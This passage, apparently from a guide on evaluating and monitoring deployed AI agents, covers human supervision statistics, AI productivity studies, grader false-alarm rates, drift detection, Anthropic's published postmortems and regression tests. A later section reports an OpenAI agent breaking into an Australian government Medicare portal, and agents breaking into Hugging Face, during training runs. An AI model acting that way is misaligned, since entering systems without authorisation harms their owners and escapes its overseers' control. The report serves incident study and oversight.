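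People in Yan's experiment who had to approve every action still allowed many they had not requested, so manual approval doesn't prove that users distrust the agent or review its actions carefully.

Interruptions are informative, but users interrupt for several reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had already received enough help. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks.

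The agent's own behaviour affects the figures too. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. If a new version asked fewer questions, people might have to interrupt it more often even if their trust had not changed.

To judge supervision, a team needs to know which actions were wrong. Suppose the shop's staff can stop the refund agent's larger payments before they are sent, and an expert later audits 1,000 of these payments from January and 1,000 from June.

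| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that staff stopped | 50 | 90 |
| Wrong payments proposed | 40 | 120 |
| Wrong payments that staff stopped | 30 | 60 |
| Share of wrong payments stopped | 75% | 50% |

The agent was making three times as many errors, and staff caught a smaller share of them, even though the share of payments they stopped rose from 5% to 9%. Without the audit, the shop could easily mistake that rise for closer supervision.

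### Labels made by a model, from one company's users

Claude itself produced many of the labels in Anthropic's study, including the risk of an action, the complexity of a task and whether a person was involved. This let Anthropic classify nearly a million tool calls without employees reading customers' private data, but it also meant they couldn't check most of the labels by hand.

Where Anthropic could check the labels, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The 73% figure for human involvement is therefore probably too high. Claude also could not reliably distinguish real actions from tests. Some of the riskiest groups of actions involved apparent data theft, and Anthropic believes many of these were security evaluations.

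The same caution applies to a result from Anthropic's staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged which tasks were hardest and whether they had succeeded. If it graded newer models' work more leniently, some of the improvement would be measurement error. A team that uses a model to label its own traffic should have people label a random sample from each period, with customers' permission, to see whether the model's errors change.

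Anthropic's data also cover only its own models. Customer service made up at most a few percent of tool calls, so the study provides little evidence about refund agents. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, which makes it easier to let an agent proceed and correct it afterwards, but a customer who is refused a refund can't check the decision that way.

Later data from Anthropic cover about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. By then, users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. These hours measure use, but not necessarily benefit, because people can also spend more time with an agent when it needs more correction. The sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it is better suited to comparing people than to following one person's habits over time.

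### Five hours and 42 minutes

Anthropic contrasts turn lengths in Claude Code with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while Anthropic's is the time the agent ran, so comparing them doesn't show that people let the agent do only a seventh of what it can.

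| | METR's estimate | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Whose time | A person's, doing the task alone | The agent's, in one turn |
| What it describes | The difficulty at which the agent succeeds half the time | The length that one turn in a thousand exceeds |
| Setting | Test tasks without human help or real consequences | Real work, with questions and interruptions |

Suppose an agent takes 20 minutes to finish a job that would take a person five hours. METR's scale counts the job as five hours, while Anthropic's counts the turn as 20 minutes. A faster model would shorten the turn without changing how long the job would take a person. The agent might also stop halfway to ask a question, which would split the same job into two turns.

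Anthropic suggests that the figures together show people giving agents less freedom than the agents could handle, though it acknowledges that the figures are not directly comparable. The claim may be true, but this comparison is not good evidence for it. A better test would have experts estimate how long each task in a random sample of real sessions would take a person. The evaluator could then compare tasks of the same difficulty in testing and in use. Even if people were giving agents only easy tasks, that could be sensible, because a 50% success rate is far too low for much real work.

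### When a company doubles its output

How much people use an agent does not show whether they benefit from it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The measure was the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that have been accepted) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

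The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred at about the same time for all developers, so the comparison cannot show whether AI caused it. Using two other methods, they estimated average gains from adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. They argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

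The target also gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, an example of Goodhart's law (a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target). He and colleagues found little sign of such splitting. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than the total. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how much the additional code was worth to the company's customers.

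The count also left out a large change in supervision. The number of pull requests across the company tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares apply to the months above, the number of pull requests per developer that got a written human comment rose only from about eight to nine a month, while the number merged or closed without any human review rose from about two to 14. People did roughly as much detailed reviewing as before, although the amount of code to review had more than doubled.

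The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, so there was no sign of a sudden fall in quality. But this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and spending per pull request increased more than tenfold.

This company was a favourable case because it had many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools. The gain from adopting AI was 44% in its newer projects and 12% in those begun before 2022, and the 12% gain was not statistically significant.

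Human review declines more in some places than in others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes without traces of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with such traces. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for it.

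### From code to releases

More pull requests do not necessarily lead to more software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. They matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the same week were probably using it privately.

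The study covers tools that complete code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out an assigned task alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of a program.

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
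| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that still depends on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Their estimates imply that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version of their model with equal weights shows what this means:

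output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

With an elasticity of 0.25, the exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If code and human effort both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, which is about the most that extra code alone can add. If human effort doubles along with the code, output doubles. An organisation in this position would gain more from faster reviews than from more code.

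Releases are also an imperfect measure. If each release now contains more features, the 30% understates the increase in useful work. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The new apps may be of poor quality, or people may need more time to find them. The data don't cover software that companies build for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

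### Measuring benefit for the refund agent

Activity counts are most misleading when AI makes the activity easy, as in METR's first trial, where developers wrote more code but took longer. Counting messages sent or conversations closed would be a similar mistake for the imaginary refund agent. The shop should instead count claims that were settled correctly and stayed settled.

It also needs a comparison that continues after release. The shop could keep sending a random 1% of customers to its staff, about 500 conversations a week, and follow both groups for 60 days. Suppose it finds the following:

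| | Agent | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Claims closed at first contact | 90% | 86% |
| Claims closed and not reopened within 60 days | 78% | 83% |

The agent does better on the first measure but worse on the second, because more of its customers come back with the same problem. With 500 conversations in the staff group, the difference on the second measure is larger than chance would normally produce. The shop should still audit a sample from both groups, since a customer who accepts a wrongful refusal never reopens the claim.

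At six minutes per conversation, the comparison takes about 50 hours of staff time a week. The shop could reduce the total by running the comparison for only one week each quarter and whenever it changes the agent or its refund policy.

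## Finding faults in live traffic and turning them into tests

With 50,000 conversations a week, people can read only a small share, so software has to choose most of what they look at. For the imaginary refund agent, a workable routine is:

1. Record every transcript, together with the outcome in the order and payment systems and the versions of the model, instructions and tools.
2. Use code to check hard rules on every conversation. For example, a refund must never exceed the price paid.
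3. Have a model grade a sample of conversations, or all of them if the budget allows, for faults that code can't recognise, such as a misleading explanation.
4. Send the flagged conversations to experienced staff, along with some chosen at random.
5. Set alerts that call someone when a hard rule fails or a fault becomes clearly more common than usual.
6. Withdraw the new version or repair it, and compensate the customers it harmed.
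7. Turn the fault into a regression test, so that a later version can't bring it back unnoticed.

Staff need to read randomly chosen conversations because a grader checks only for faults that someone has already thought of. Complete records are most useful once the team has found a fault. For example, if a shop's agent has been counting the return period from the wrong date, the shop can search the records for every claim the agent refused as late and pay the customers it owes.

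### How many flags are real

Suppose 0.1% of the refund agent's conversations contain a particular fault, such as a false statement about a customer's rights. A model grader catches 90% of these faults and clears 99.9% of sound conversations. In a week it produces:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | about 50 | about 95 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 49,900 | about 49,905 |
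| All conversations | 50 | 49,950 | 50,000 |

The grader wrongly flags only one sound conversation in a thousand, but more than half of its flags are false alarms because sound conversations far outnumber faulty ones. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred, it would raise about 500 false alarms a week, and only 8% of its flags would be correct.

The formula that Lee and colleagues recommend for correcting pass rates also works for faults. Let t be the true fault rate, c the share of faults that the grader catches, and a the share of sound conversations that it wrongly flags. Then:

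flagged rate = c × t + a × (1 − t)

t = (flagged rate − a) / (c − a)

Here the flagged rate is 95 in 50,000, or 0.19%, and the formula gives (0.0019 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

The correction is only as good as the values of a and c. Suppose the team believes that the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of sound conversations, but the real figure is 0.2%:

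| True fault rate | Flags expected | Flags received | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 145 | 0.21% |
| 10% | 4,545 | 4,590 | 10.1% |

The same small mistake doubles the estimate for the rare fault but hardly changes the estimate for the common one. A mistake about c, the share of faults the grader catches, distorts the estimates less. If the grader catches 80% of faults and the team believes it catches 90%, both estimates are 11% too low.

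A false-alarm rate this small is hard to measure. Among 1,000 conversations without faults, a grader with a 0.1% rate would flag about one, and a grader with a 0.2% rate about two. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that estimating a failure rate takes more labels as the rate falls, and the same applies to false alarms. To estimate any small rate to within about 20% either way, a team needs roughly 100 cases, which takes 100,000 conversations at a rate of 0.1%.

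For a rare fault, it is therefore better to have people check every flag. At three minutes each, 95 flags take less than five hours, and the team learns that the grader caught 45 faults without estimating a. Dividing by 0.9 gives 50 faults in total. Chance alone could move the weekly estimate between about 36 and 67, so the team could not detect a 30% rise from one week's figures.

The team still needs a way to estimate the 0.9, the share of faults the grader catches. The grader missed five faults among 49,905 unflagged conversations, and a random sample of 500 of these has only a 5% chance of including one. If the team found none in that sample, there could still be as many as 300 missed faults, at 95% confidence. The team can instead test the grader on a few hundred known faults from the sandbox and count how many it catches, though real faults may be harder to recognise.

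For more common faults, the team can measure both of the grader's error rates on a random sample of live traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns against using a convenient set of examples instead, because graders may make more mistakes on the riskiest or most widely seen material. Even with a random sample, a weak grader makes the correction unreliable. If it catches 60% of faults and wrongly flags 50% of sound conversations, c − a is only 0.1, and a one-point error in the flagged rate moves the estimate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same instability.

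### Too many flags, or none

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had the false-alarm problem with its live graders. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that the graders flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million checks over six months. A second model did not support 94% of the flags. The second model could also have been wrong, but when the company used fixed rules and human judgement to check the graders' 4,002 flags on 2,482 invented conversations, it found that only 24 were real.

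MagicSchool then rewrote most of the graders' instructions to count only clear or serious failures, and chose a suitable model for each kind of fault. Most graders now judge a response up to five times and flag it only if it fails every time. On the same invented conversations, the revised graders raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct. They also caught all 570 severe failures that the company had prepared as a safety check.

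The improvement is large, but the company had tuned the graders on those 2,482 conversations, so false alarms may be more common in new traffic. The severe failures were also deliberately obvious. A single lenient verdict is enough to keep a subtler fault out of the main queue, so Rohlfs and colleagues consider this design unsuitable for blocking harmful replies as they happen.

A grader that never flags anything is more dangerous, because people can mistake the lack of flags for a lack of faults. With no flags, the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the true fault rate is. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic check passed all 100 test conversations, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

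The model grader had flagged many of the problems. In 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs, but none of these notes led to a failing verdict because the developers had tied the verdict only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. The grader also had only three scoring categories, and it put 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice".

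A test program had generated the conversations and favoured difficult situations, so the grader might miss a smaller share of faults with ordinary customers. But the missing connection would hide faults in any traffic. A team can check for a missing connection by sending a known faulty conversation through the live checks every day and confirming that it reaches a reviewer.

Reviewers miss faults as well. When two people separately labelled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the disagreements were real defects that one person had overlooked. Having two people read each case is worthwhile for faults with serious consequences.

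### Signals from customers

Customers' reactions can lead the team to faults that no grader was looking for. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse and skewed towards severe problems, and notes that users rarely explain why something failed. For the refund agent, the main signals differ in how soon they arrive and whom they represent:

| Signal | Delay | Bias | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Hours to weeks | Favours errors that customers notice and that cost them money | A small share of customers |
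| Thumbs-down | Minutes | Some customers dislike a correct refusal | Only customers who click |
| Abandoned conversation | Hours | Includes people who got their answer and left | Every conversation |
| Reversed transaction | Days to months | Includes ordinary corrections and changes of mind | Only conversations that led to a payment |

A jump in thumbs-down ratings or abandoned conversations appears early enough for the team to stop a canary release. Reversed payments are better evidence that money went to the wrong place, but by the time they appear, the new version may be serving everyone. They also can't be used to detect wrongful refusals, because a refused request leaves no payment to reverse.

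These signals help staff choose which conversations to read. Suppose staff find faults in 12 of 100 abandoned conversations and in 2 of 100 random ones. They then find six times as many faults per hour by reading abandoned conversations. But they need the random sample to estimate the agent's overall fault rate, which is about 2%.

Random audits also help the team interpret complaints. If audits find 60 wrongful refusals and only 6 of the affected customers complained, five complaints in a week suggest about 50 wrongful refusals. The team has to repeat this comparison from time to time, since a new complaint button could double complaints even if the agent hasn't changed.

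### Finding out what has changed

Drift is a change over time in what users ask, in the tools or in the agent's behaviour. Comparing each week with the one before can miss a slow decline. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 90% of conversations for the first four weeks after release and then loses half a point every week. With 1,000 graded conversations a week, the difference between consecutive weeks has a margin of error of 2.6 points, so the weekly comparisons will probably all look normal. Comparing each week with a fixed baseline, the 4,000 conversations from the first four weeks, reduces the margin to 2.1 points. By the fifth week of the decline, the success rate is 2.5 points below the baseline, which is more than that margin.

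When the live score falls, the agent may be no worse than before. One day, the pass rate of MagicSchool's grader for factual accuracy dropped from 97% to 11%. The supplier had upgraded the model behind the grader, and the company spent considerable time confirming that its product had not changed. A team can separate the possible causes by rerunning a fixed set of tasks and by grading a fixed set of saved transcripts again:

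| Fixed tasks | Saved transcripts | Likely cause of a lower live score |
|---|---|---|
| Same success rate | Same grades | Users or live tools have changed |
| Lower success rate | Same grades | The agent has changed |
| Any result | Lower grades | The grader has changed, and perhaps the agent too |

If code checks the outcomes of the fixed tasks, a change in the model grader can't affect their results. The tasks should run on the same servers as live traffic, with simulated payments, because a separate test system may not have the fault.

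If users' requests have changed, the team can calculate how much of the decline that change explains. If the agent still handles 95% of plain returns and 60% of disputed charges correctly, a rise in disputes from 10% to 30% of conversations would alone lower its overall success rate from 91.5% to 84.5%. If the measured rate is 82%, the other 2.5 points need another explanation.

Human grades can drift too. *Reliability of AI Agents* describes a company whose trainers scored 2,611 recordings of live interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026. Only three trainers did the scoring, so if a stricter one had scored more of the later batches, the agent could have appeared to get worse. A team can check for this by mixing some old conversations into each new batch. The researchers left the final batch out of their trend estimates because it was incomplete, with only 35 recordings.

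If the shop checks 20 measures every day and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get 1.4 false alarms a week on average. To reduce that to one every three months, the shop would have to trigger an alert only when a measure rises about 3.3 standard deviations above its baseline.

The shop could instead require two days in a row above two standard deviations. If the daily results are independent, this rule gives about as many false alarms as the stricter daily limit. It also has a better chance of catching a lasting rise of three standard deviations within two days, at 71% compared with 62%. Payments to strangers should still trigger an alert at once, because waiting for a second day would cost another customer money.

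### Faults that Anthropic's tests missed

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two periods in which users noticed faults before its tests detected them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026.

| Cause | Began | Fixed or reversed | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | Worse replies, often repeatedly for the same person |
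| A faulty server setting | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or errors in code |
| A hidden compiler bug | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 and 12 September | Worse replies from Haiku 3.5 and possibly other models |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
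| Word limits in the instructions | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Worse code |

The 2025 faults came from the systems that run the models. The routing fault, which sent requests to the wrong kind of server, at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic shared work among its servers made the fault more common, and two days later it peaked at 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing.

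Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its benchmarks did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company had also released changes to small canary groups first. Its privacy rules made examples harder to find because they limit when engineers can read conversations that users have not reported.

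The refund agent's overall success rate would be a poor way to find such a fault. Suppose 0.8% of conversations go to a faulty server, where the agent's success rate drops from 90% to 45%. The overall rate falls by only 0.36 points, and detecting that would take about 110,000 conversations before the change and as many after it. If the shop compared the servers with each other, about 20 conversations from each would be enough.

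After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed tests that more reliably tell working systems from broken ones and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release and began building better tools for investigating users' reports without compromising their privacy.

The 2026 faults were in Claude Code's harness and settings, and each got past the tests for a different reason. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning because long delays made the program appear frozen. Its tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, which the company considered a good trade, but users disagreed. The company had misjudged what its users preferred, so a more precise test would not have prevented this mistake.

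The deletion fault came from a change meant to save money and time when a user returned after more than an hour. The program should have cleared old reasoning once, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's staff did not catch the fault. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, so engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

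Anthropic had tested the word limits internally for several weeks and found no decline. It later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. A drop this small is easy to miss even with several hundred tasks.

Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the same version as the public. It will also run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes the instructions, and more gradually introduce changes that might reduce intelligence. These measures would probably have helped with the word limits. They protect less against a fault that appears only after an idle hour, unless a test includes that hour.

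In both periods, several faults overlapped and affected different users, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause. A team can make such complaints easier to interpret by recording the version, server and settings for each one. If sessions resumed after an hour's break make up 5% of traffic but 40% of complaints, engineers can start by investigating those sessions.

### Time to detect and time to notify

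A team can find a fault quickly but be slow to tell the people it affects. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says this happened during internal training and evaluation, so no customer was using the agent. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

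Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents that the government released to parliament:

| Event, in Australian time | Date | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaches the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI has documented the breach | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | At least 29 days |
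| The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September | About 36 hours |

Detecting the breach took up to 54 days, and notification took at least another 29. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing past training and evaluation runs, a review it began after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The review was possible only because OpenAI still had the records. A company that deletes its transcripts after 30 days could not search for a fault that began two months earlier.

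Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI said its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. Earlier detection could have shortened the 54 days, but not the later 29-day delay. OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to investigate and give the government a full account, but acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

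OpenAI had sent its email to an address meant for security tips from the public, and no one read it for a day and a half. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister complained the company had taken too long to reveal the breach.

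A company can notify users of a fault before it can fully explain it. During the faults of 2025, Anthropic told users on a public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it was investigating before it had published the causes. If the refund agent discloses a customer's address, the shop can tell her that day what it knows and send the details later. The shop should decide in advance who sends such messages and how soon, and someone should follow up until the recipient replies.

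### From an incident to a regression test

Anthropic recommends that the team responsible for an incident write a test for it and keep it in the suite permanently. Suppose the refund agent refuses a valid claim on an order that arrived in two parcels, because it counted the 30 days from the first delivery instead of the second. The team rebuilds the order in the sandbox with invented customer details and both delivery dates, then writes a grader that checks for the correct refund.

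The test should fail on the faulty version, or it isn't testing the fault. One run may not be enough to see this. If the agent makes the mistake in only 10% of such conversations, the team needs about 30 runs for a 96% chance of seeing the test fail. After the repair, 30 clean runs are good evidence that the fault has become rarer, but the agent could still make the mistake in almost 10% of cases. With 300 clean runs, the upper limit is 1%.

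The team should also add cases where the second parcel arrived 29 and 31 days ago, to catch a repair that approves every claim on a split order. It helps to withhold a few similar cases from the people making the repair, so that they can't fit it to the test.

Some tests have to recreate unusual conditions. A test for Claude Code's deletion fault would start a session, move a simulated clock forward by more than an hour, and continue for several turns. It would then check that the reasoning from after the break was still there. A test that sent all its messages within a few minutes would pass every time, even with the fault present.

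As incidents accumulate, the suite gains more tests for faults the team has already fixed, so its pass rate is a poor estimate of live quality. Anthropic suggests comparing the number of regressions that tests catch with the number that reach production. If tests catch 12 in three months and live monitoring finds another 8, the suite has caught at most 60%, since others may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also recommends measuring how long each incident takes to become a permanent test. Until that test exists, another change can reintroduce the fault without anyone noticing before release.
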